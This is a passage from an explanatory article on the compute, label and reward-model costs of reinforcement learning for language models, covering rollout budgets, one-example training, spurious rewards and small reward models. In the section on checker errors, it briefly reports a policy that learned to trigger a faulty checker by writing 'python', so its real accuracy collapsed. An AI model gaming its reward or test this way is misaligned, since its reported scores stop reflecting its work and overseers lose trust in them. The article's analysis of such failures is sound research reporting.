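score = start + slope × log(compute / reference compute)

Over a limited range, a sigmoid is hard to tell from a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In the table above, recipe A gains 0.16 between 200 and 2,000 GPU-hours and another 0.16 between 2,000 and 20,000. Extending a straight line through those points would give 0.73 at 200,000 GPU-hours, but the sigmoid gives 0.60.

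Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both laws on two runs of the same 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, almost perfectly, and then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. The run trained on maths and code levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Two runs with such short extensions are too little evidence to show which law is better, and both may be reasonable approximations over short distances. For budgeting, the sigmoid is the more cautious choice because it allows for the possibility that more compute will achieve almost nothing.

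How predictable a score is also depends on what it measures. Cheng, Huang and colleagues could predict maths results more reliably than coding and planning results. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, similarly found that a rating of game-playing agents based on which agent won more often followed a predictable trend as compute grew, but the average game score did not.

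### Dividing a fixed budget

A team that has settled on a budget still has to decide how to divide it:

total rollouts = prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × steps

A team with a budget of 1,024,000 rollouts and 32 prompts per step could use 8 rollouts per prompt for 4,000 steps, 64 for 500 steps or 512 for about 62 steps. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared such divisions on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using about 120,000 GPU-hours.

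The best number of rollouts per prompt rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Models trained with small groups of rollouts improved fastest at first, because small groups allow more updates, but they stopped improving sooner. On problems the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, groups of up to 512 were worthwhile at the largest budgets. The best size was smaller on problems it solved no more than about 6% of the time. A larger group is more likely to include a rare success, but it also uses a lot of compute on problems the policy still cannot solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems the policy has started to solve.

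Larger groups seem to help partly because problems interfere with one another. An update that improves the policy on one problem can make it worse on another, and some problems that the model initially solved about half the time were almost never solved by the end of training. With the same compute, larger groups produced more even progress across problems. The number of prompts per step mattered less. On the easier problems, changing it within the tested range shifted the final score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of rollouts per prompt. On the harder problems, the shifts were 2.2% for prompts per step and 3.1% for rollouts per prompt.

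Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per prompt when they kept the total batch size the same. This is compatible with the result from Cheng, Xie and colleagues, because the latter tested groups of up to 2,048 rollouts and let the number of steps vary. A team with a small compute budget will probably work in the range where the exact number of rollouts per prompt matters little. Cheng, Xie and colleagues recommend using the smallest number of prompts per step that keeps training stable, choosing the group size to suit the compute budget, and using the remaining compute for more steps.

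A small set of prompts limits how much compute is useful. With 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per prompt. With 500 problems, performance peaked at 256 rollouts per prompt, and at 512 the policy overfitted and scored lower on new problems.

Many other methods aim to reduce the computing power used for rollouts, but their savings are hard to compare. Some make each rollout faster, and others reduce the number of rollouts that the policy needs. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 had reported improvements on both measures. A method that halves the computing power used per rollout but needs three times as many rollouts would use 50% more overall.

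### Reinforcement learning's share of the total

Reinforcement learning used to take little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. By the end of 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a budget for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other late stages, of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

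Two developers have since gone much further. Cursor's announcement *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. Cursor gives no absolute figures and does not separate reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training.

Reflection reports that it pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning ran for about four weeks on up to roughly 10,500 GPUs of the same type, or at most 7.1 million GPU-hours. That is up to 2.2 times as much as pretraining, but the ratio is lower if the full fleet ran for only part of that time. The ratio would probably be lower still if measured in calculations rather than GPU-hours, because generation uses the GPUs less efficiently. Reinforcement learning produced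 more than 100 million rollouts, which took an average of no more than about four GPU-minutes each.

These four figures show that reinforcement learning can now use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. They don't establish a typical share for the industry, because they measure slightly different things and come from developers who chose to publish them.

The final training run also uses only part of a developer's computing power. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used at most a quarter of the GPU-hours in their study. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

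### What one task does not need

Much of this money goes toward training on many kinds of tasks. Reflection collected several million tasks for Beam and filtered them down to nearly a million, covering mathematics, science, programming, web search and office work. It wanted skills to carry over from one field to another, and some did. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a part of the run that included no search tasks.

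Such transfer is much less dependable than improvement on the trained task itself. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models from different families on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. An organisation with one application needs only the improvement on its own task, although it should check that training hasn't damaged anything else it relies on.

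Training for a specific application also requires generating far less text. Suppose an insurer trains a model to write 300-token claims summaries, using 32 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and 300 steps. The run would generate 76,800 summaries, or about 23 million tokens. Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up can generate almost as many tokens in two steps. The insurer's model would also have to read the claims files, which could be long, but it can process a file's tokens in parallel.

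The insurer can start from a model whose developer has already paid for pretraining and general reinforcement learning, and it can use published recipes instead of repeating the experiments behind them. It has no reason to prefer recipe A to recipe B if it plans to stop at 2,000 GPU-hours. With only a few hundred distinct claims to train on, the model may well start to overfit before then.

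## Reinforcement learning from a few checkable examples

If a program can check the answers, an organisation doesn't need a reward model or the preference pairs to train one. Each training example needs only a prompt and something for the program to check against, usually a known answer. The policy can attempt each example thousands of times without new labels, and scoring an attempt takes almost no compute. When OpenAI announced a reinforcement fine-tuning service in December 2024, it told customers that "dozens" of examples could be enough. *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* (Interconnects, 2024) explains that this kind of training may go over the same few examples hundreds or thousands of times, while fine-tuning on example answers usually takes one or two passes.

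### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

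The team looked most closely at a different problem, about wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got every step right except the last, which was to calculate the cube root of 2,048 (about 12.7). The dataset gave the answer as 12.8, but training worked about equally well with either number. The table shows the results of training four models on the sail problem alone.

| Starting model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Six-benchmark average before | Six-benchmark average after |
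|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 72.8 | 17.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 22.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 45.8 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.0 | 78.0 | 37.4 | 44.3 |

The Llama model gained little, but even all 1,209 problems raised its average only to 19.8%. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model, did better with a greater variety of problems. Sixteen problems raised its average to 47.9%.

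To fill a batch, the team copied the problem 128 times and generated eight rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 per step. Within 100 steps, the policy was solving the problem almost every time, and a group of eight correct rollouts provides no learning signal. But the team had added an entropy term, which encourages varied output, so the policy still made occasional mistakes. If one rollout in eight is wrong, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each correct rollout 0.38, so it penalizes rare mistakes strongly. The average test score rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. By step 1,860, the policy's solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to the test problems still read normally.

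One-example training saves labels but not computing power. At 1,024 rollouts per step, 1,860 steps take about 1.9 million rollouts, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need more computation than ordinary training. They also needed all 1,209 labels to choose the problem, because they first trained on the whole set and ranked problems by how much the policy's accuracy on them varied. The choice did not matter much, however. Of the 14 problems they tried alone, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two were a problem with a wrong label and one too hard for the model.

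### Where the improvement comes from

A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem about a sail. Wang and colleagues concluded that the base model already had the mathematical ability and that training brought it out.

Some of the gain from training on one problem came from better formatting. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model put only 60% of its MATH-500 answers in the box where the checker looked for them. Rewarding every boxed answer, right or wrong, raised its average on six benchmarks from 17.6% to 29.2%, two-thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers to the same problem. Putting the sail problem and a solution in the 7-billion-weight model's prompt, without any training, raised its average from 22.4% to 37.4%, close to the 40.2% it reached with training. The same prompt raised the smaller model's average only to 25.5%.

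Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several kinds of reward. Their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, showed that the reward barely had to be correct for the model to improve.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
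| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Random and wrong-answer rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and training on one example often failed too. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference between these models and the Qwen model to Qwen's tendency to reason by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Qwen answered correctly 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were useless.

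Rewarding answers by coin toss should not push the policy in any particular direction. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the drift to GRPO's cap on how far an update can usefully move a token's probability. Suppose the cap is 20% of that probability in either direction. A token at 90% cannot rise by that much without passing 100%, so the cap only affects its decreases, which are no longer rewarded below 72%. For a token at 10%, the cap takes effect at both 12% and 8%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the policy already does most. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and argues that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that a coin toss could reward.

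Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word. The paper also tested reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

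Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that an OLMo model gained from random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared a checkpoint from the end of its main pretraining with one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen data. Both were then trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. On rollouts from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The difference must come from what each model had already learned.

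Results varied widely between runs. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the best of 16 runs raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking out the best run requires correct labels, so random rewards, though interesting as an experiment, don't avoid the need for labelling.

Some published gains are also measured from starting scores that are too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including the one-example and spurious-reward papers, with official or standardised scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored worse than the untrained model did when tested properly.

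The claim that training mainly brings out existing ability still holds, but the reported size of the one-example gains on Qwen models does not. It therefore makes sense for an organisation with its own task to test the untrained model fairly first, with clear format instructions and a few solved examples in the prompt. If the organisation's data has never been public, memorised answers are unlikely to inflate its results. However, the model may also have less hidden ability to bring out than it has for school mathematics.

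### Buying fewer labels

In 2026, researchers have shifted from testing how few examples can work to studying which ones are worth labelling. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on sets of 8, 16, 128, 256 and 1,209 problems. The model reached nearly the same accuracy with every set of 16 or more, but lower accuracy with the set of 8. Sixteen is a more believable minimum than one, although this is the same model family and the same doubts about its test scores apply.

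Zhang and colleagues also reduced the number of rollouts. Their method generates one rollout for each problem in a batch, then picks the problem whose past rewards have varied most, with a bonus for problems it has rarely picked. It generates a full group only for that problem. With 128 problems per batch and groups of eight, each step needs eight rollouts for the chosen problem and one for each of the other 127, which makes 135 instead of 1,024.

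*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) starts with unlabelled questions. The model writes one solution to each, and the method counts the points where the model seems to abandon one line of reasoning and start another. A high count suggests that the model will often be wrong, so people label those questions. Questions with a moderate count stay in training without labels, and the method treats the model's most common answer as correct. It discards questions with a very low count because the model has little left to learn from them. With labels for 29.3% of the questions, the trained model beat one trained with labels for all of them, and training was 2.75 times faster. The method also needs a small labelled sample to set its thresholds, and the model still has to generate a full group of rollouts for every question that stays in training.

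Other methods make the choice at a different stage. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) chooses questions for labelling during training, after the policy has generated its group of answers, so it needs fewer labels but just as many rollouts. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) picks examples before training by measuring how far the model's hidden state moves between the start and end of one solution. *DUET* (2026) decides which prompts get rollouts and how long each rollout may be, and does not change the labelling. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it beat ordinary GRPO while generating half as many tokens.

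### What the task has to look like

In its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI requires that experts agree on the ideal output. OpenAI also advises customers that the starting model must already succeed sometimes, that its scores must vary, and that it must not be able to succeed by guessing.

The need for some initial success follows from how GRPO works. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts is

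1 − (1 − p)^16

At a success rate of 1%, about 15% of groups contain at least one success. The other 85% contain only failures and provide no training signal. At a success rate of 20%, about 97% of groups contain a success. In one pass over 500 examples, the policy would succeed at least once on about 74 examples at the 1% rate and 486 at the 20% rate. A team with a success rate near 1% can start with easier examples, use a stronger model, or fine-tune on a few expert solutions before reinforcement learning.

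Guessing causes the opposite problem, because the scores vary but are a poor measure of the model's reasoning. If an insurer's model only has to say whether a policy covers a claim, a blind guess is right half the time, and training reinforces the reasoning behind lucky guesses along with sound reasoning. The insurer could make lucky guesses rarer by also asking for the number of the deciding clause. With 40 possible clauses, a blind guess would get both answers right about once in 80 attempts.

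The checker also has to be right, or at least wrong in harmless ways. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checkers and similar automatic scorers. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Unit tests mostly err by accepting faulty programs. If the errors are random, they shrink the average training signal by a factor of

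J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05), and errors at that level mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A team should therefore read some of the highest-scoring answers during training instead of relying on the average reward.

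### An insurer's database queries

Most of this evidence comes from school and competition mathematics. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial case from the researchers' company, Scale AI, and a global insurer. The insurer's staff asked questions about financial data in plain language, and the model had to turn each one into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Experts wrote 506 examples. With each question, the model received the relevant table layouts, some similar queries and the insurer's business rules. The checker ran the model's query and compared the result with the expert's.

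Training Qwen3 models this way raised the share of correct results from 18.8% to 40.6%. Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model with 480 billion weights, got 21.9% without this training. The report's summary gives 46.9% for the trained models, presumably for the best variant.

All four percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test set had only 32 questions or a small multiple of that. With 32 questions, the improvement would be from 6 correct answers to 13, and a 95% confidence interval around 40.6% would run from about 26% to 58%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Even the best model got more than half the questions wrong.

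The checker compared two tables, but many queries used today's date, so their results could change from day to day. To make the checker work, the team had to replace the date functions with a fixed date. The team also checked whether each prompt contained enough information for a perfect query writer to produce the expert's query.

In a parallel project for a law firm, accuracy after 1,000 steps was 5% lower when the team added 500 examples it could not verify to 2,750 good ones. A team with only a few hundred labels may gain more from rechecking them than from collecting another hundred.

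### Why small adapters are enough

A team that trains on a few hundred examples has little reason to update all of a model's weights. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, even at rank 1, the smallest possible size. At rank 1, LoRA adds one column and one row of trainable numbers to each matrix, or 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

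Their explanation is that a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so the adapter has little to store. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The model had 8 billion weights, and a rank-1 adapter for it has about 3 million. Fine-tuning on a large set of written examples supplies far more information, and small adapters did fall behind in that case.

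LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, so a team that copies settings from a full fine-tuning recipe may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for updates, but it saves less computing power than the number of trainable weights suggests, because the whole model still has to generate every rollout, and generation uses most of the computing power.

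### Who can run this

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, the easiest option for small organisations. Customers upload examples and define a grader, and OpenAI runs the training. The platform is closed to new users, and existing users can create training jobs only for the coming months. Their trained models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. The platform supports reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, a model from April 2025.

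Microsoft sells a similar service through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview, which not every customer can use. Azure pauses a job when training and grading together have cost $5,000. The customer can then use the latest saved version of the model or resume training with no further spending limit. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek-AI assumed, $5,000 would rent 2,500 GPU-hours, nearly five times what the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 needed for its reinforcement learning.

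Open-weight models require more work from the customer but give more control. Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025 and charges for it by the token. Customers write the training loop and the reward on their own computers, while the company's machines generate the rollouts and update a LoRA adapter. A team can also rent GPUs and use free training software such as verl, which Wang and colleagues used for their one-example runs. Every run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with verifiable rewards, used only one or a few GPUs. For most small teams, finding someone who can tell when a run has gone wrong is harder than getting the hardware.

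### Changing the prompt instead

Some teams may not need to train any weights. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves the prompt instead. The model attempts a few tasks, then a language model reads the attempts and any feedback, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps several prompts, each the best on different examples, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

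GEPA uses information that a right-or-wrong score leaves out. For example, if a query fails because it names a column that doesn't exist, reinforcement learning receives only a 0, but GEPA can read the database's error message and add the correct column name to the prompt.

In the first version of the paper, GEPA beat GRPO by 10% on average over four tasks, and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO had a budget of 24,000 rollouts, which is realistic for a small team but far fewer than the 1.9 million in the longest sail-problem run. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GEPA would beat a long training run. A long prompt also makes every later request more expensive, while a trained model can work with a short one. GEPA is still sensible to try first, because it needs the same examples and checker as reinforcement learning.

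### Demonstrations or answers

A team that decides to train has to decide how to divide its budget between two kinds of labels. Experts can write complete solutions for the model to imitate, or only the final answers for a checker to use. If a full solution costs $20 and an answer costs $5 (invented prices), $10,000 buys 500 solutions, 2,000 answers or, split evenly, 250 solutions and 1,000 answers.

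The exact split of an annotation budget between imitation and the reinforcement learning that follows it may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) compares many splits of a fixed budget. A wide range of splits came within 2% to 10% of the best one, and the range widened as models grew. Splits that worked on small models also worked on large ones, even when the two kinds of label had different prices. A team can therefore try a few splits on a small model and use the best one for the larger model it wants to train.

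How much reinforcement learning adds after imitation depends on the task. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods on the same tasks and found that imitation alone came close to the maximum score, which left little for reinforcement learning to improve. In the law firm project, by contrast, Chan and colleagues found reinforcement learning beat imitation of selected GPT-5 answers by about 10 percentage points. Those answers came from another model rather than the firm's lawyers, so expert solutions might have narrowed the gap. A team that already has expert solutions can fine-tune on them first and measure how often the model still fails before starting reinforcement learning.

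## Reward models trained on a few thousand preferences

If no program can check the answers, an organisation has to learn its reward from preference pairs, and a few thousand pairs are rarely enough to train a reward model in the usual way. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, well above Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons. The model picked the better summary in only 56.5% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers have tried to make better use of small sets by starting from a model that already compares answers well, creating extra pairs, and choosing more carefully which pairs to label.

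### Starting from a model that already compares answers

GRAM is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the letter A or B for the better one. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 3 and 8 billion weights in two stages. In the first, the model learned to write both answers to each of 400,000 prompts, without preference labels, which taught it the range of answers a prompt can have. In the second, it learned to predict the letter of the better answer from 400,000 labelled general pairs. An organisation can then fine-tune it on a few thousand pairs of its own.

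The second stage treats each label as 90% certain instead of 100%, a technique called label smoothing. If d is the model's raw score for the preferred answer minus its raw score for the other, the loss is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−d))) + 0.1 × d

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which always falls as the gap widens. With the added term, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability, so greater confidence does not lower it further. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, smoothing raised the smaller model's accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6%.

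To score a single rollout, GRAM compares it with a reference answer from the policy, once in each order. If GRAM gives the rollout an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and a 60% chance when it comes second, the reward is the average, 0.7.

After fine-tuning on 3,000 pairs of summaries, GRAM chose correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on 92,000 pairs. But its general training data also included summaries, so these 3,000 pairs were probably not the first labelled summaries it was trained on.

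Another experiment is more useful to a small team because it used no general labels. The model learned from 100,000 unlabelled pairs of answers and then from 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. Its accuracy was 56.5% with no unlabelled pairs, 67.4% when the unlabelled pairs contained no summaries, 71.6% when they contained some, and 74.7% when they were all summaries. A language model can write unlabelled pairs cheaply, so an insurer could generate thousands of summaries of its own claims before labelling any.

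Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO, using the general version of GRAM as the reward model. GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to a benchmark's standard answers 12.6% of the time, up from 4.6% before training and compared with 8.8% for the best rival reward model. They tested the version adapted with 3,000 pairs only for accuracy, which doesn't show how accurate it would remain when a policy optimises against it.

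Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made it judge each labelled pair several times:

1. The model learns from example reasoning to think in writing before it gives a verdict.
2. It writes several judgements of each pair without seeing the label.
3. Judgements that agree with the label count as right and the others as wrong. Each right judgement forms a training pair with each wrong one, so two right and three wrong judgements give six pairs from a single label.
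4. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred text more probable and rejected text less probable without a separate reward model.

A pair gets more weight if the model wrote both judgements confidently. With the formula's simplest setting, a pair of confident judgements gets a weight of 4.0, and a pair of unconfident ones gets 2.1.

Trained on 3,000 preference pairs from a public dataset, GFRIEND scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 65.0% for the untrained model and 61.2% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. That baseline looks too weak, since it scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two other tests, which is worse than guessing. Trained on 3,000 medical pairs, GFRIEND scored 83% on 500 test pairs. GPT-4o scored 81% without that training, a difference within the margin of error of about 3 points.

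In an ablation, removing either the repeated judgements or the weighting reduced accuracy from 83.9% to below 68%, slightly worse than the ordinary reward model. This also raises doubts, because it is surprising that changing the weights by a factor of about two should matter so much. Zhao and colleagues tested GFRIEND only as a judge and did not train a policy with it.

### Creating extra pairs

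Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, created new training pairs without writing any text. A language model reads each prompt and answer, and the method keeps the hidden state from its last layer. A small network, called a variational autoencoder, compresses that state to 16 numbers and learns to rebuild it. It also learns to keep preferred and rejected answers apart. The method then adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results and rebuilds a hidden state from each. A state made from a preferred answer counts as preferred, and one made from a rejected answer counts as rejected. Finally, another small network learns to score hidden states from the real and synthetic pairs together. (Even simpler linear scorers can read a reward from hidden states.)

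Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used each scorer to pick the best of 16 answers, then rated the picks with a strong separate reward model. Expanding the data eightfold with synthetic states raised the average rating from 1.43 to 2.20. The usual method, which generates new answers and has another model label them, reached 1.93 with the same amount of data and took 5.2 hours on one GPU instead of 0.4. On summaries, synthetic states raised the rating from 0.78 to 1.48, compared with 1.23 for the usual method. Even with only 100 real pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the rating from 0.68 to 0.93.

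The synthetic pairs contain no new information about what people prefer. They probably help by keeping the scorer from fitting the quirks of individual answers. If none of an insurer's 1,000 pairs includes a summary that cites the wrong clause, adding noise will not train the scorer to detect that mistake. Too much noise can also reverse which answer in a pair is better when the two were almost equally good.

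This scorer helped train a policy, but by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. It chose the best of 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a model was fine-tuned on those choices. In 61% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred that model's answers to those of a model trained on the text-based scorer's choices. One round of choosing among 16 answers puts much less optimization pressure on a scorer than thousands of reinforcement learning updates would.

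Preference pairs can also be made without human labeling by damaging good text and always treating the undamaged version as preferred. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) cut passages off mid-sentence, shuffled their sentences or replaced them with text that belonged to another prompt. They used the resulting reward models to train policies with 70 to 410 million parameters. PPO improved on fine-tuning when the policy was already fluent and the reward model could distinguish good text from bad, but the reward model's errors could also make a policy produce incoherent text. To prevent this, they limited extreme rewards and skipped unstable updates.

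An insurer could damage the text in more relevant ways, such as changing the date of loss or adding a fact that isn't in the file. Its reward model would then learn to catch those errors, but not ones that nobody thought to include.

### Choosing which pairs to label

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studies which answers are worth comparing. For each prompt, 30 open models write an answer. A group of small networks estimates each answer's quality, and the spread of their estimates measures their uncertainty. A selection rule then picks two answers for a language model to label. The networks train on all the labels so far before the next batch.

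One of the best rules picks the two answers whose quality could plausibly differ the most. Suppose the quality estimates for three answers are 1.0 ± 0.2, 0.8 ± 0.2 and −0.5 ± 0.6. The first and second could differ by as much as 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the first and third by as much as 1.2 − (−1.1) = 2.3, so the rule picks the first and third. Some older rules, designed to find the best answer, often chose two strong answers. They did worse than random selection, probably because it is hard to say which of two good answers is better.

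The number of labels this saves depends on what they are for. When Melikidze and colleagues trained a policy with DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat 60,000 randomly chosen ones. A reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection. Random pairs also worked fairly well for reward models, which suggests that variety matters more for them, because a reward model has to rank answers of every quality, while a policy can learn from clear examples of better and worse ones. A team that wants a reward model should expect to save about a third of its labels rather than five-sixths. Melikidze and colleagues evaluated these reward models only on a benchmark and did not use them for reinforcement learning.

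The method also replaces some labelling with computation. With 60,000 prompts, 30 models write 1.8 million answers, and labellers never see most of them.

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which pairs to choose. Their method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. It pairs answers at random in the first round, then favours pairs with a high value of p × (1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that one answer beats the other. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one answer has a 90% chance of winning, so close matches come first.

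In a simulation with 100 items, the tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the standard method, which uses random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to rank the items more accurately. But 100 items form only 4,950 different pairs, so the standard method was comparing the same pairs repeatedly. The items were random numbers, and the experiment involved no language model or reward model. Close contests are useful for putting a fixed list in order, but a reward model has to score answers it has never seen, and the evidence from Melikidze and colleagues is much more relevant for that.

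### Small scorers

A scorer can be cheap because it needs few labels or because it has few parameters (weights), and papers often don't distinguish between the two. The number of labels determines the cost of building the scorer, while the number of parameters mainly determines the compute needed to run it. That compute matters most for best-of-N, which needs the scorer for every request, and less in reinforcement learning, where generating the rollouts usually takes far more compute than scoring them.

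In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained scorers called TinyRM, with 150 and 400 million parameters, based on ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. Each scorer takes two answers and completes a sentence that says which is better. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Scorer | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
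| TinyRM, one model per subject | 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| TinyRM, one model per subject | 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The specialist models with 150 million parameters beat the generalist with 400 million, which is encouraging for anyone with a single application. But the comparison with other reward models is not quite fair, because they have to score each answer separately in the official test. TinyRM also needed many labelled pairs: about 42,000 for safety, 55,000 for reasoning and 183,000 for chat. Pan did not use TinyRM to train a policy.

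*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefBERT, a reward model with 150 million parameters. Given a reference answer and a new answer, it predicts the new answer's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues trained it on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, then used it as the reward in GRPO to train policies with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They compared it with GRM-llama-3B, a general reward model trained on 80,000 pairs, and with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which measure how similar an answer is to the reference. The table shows the results for the larger policy.

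| Training method or reward | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
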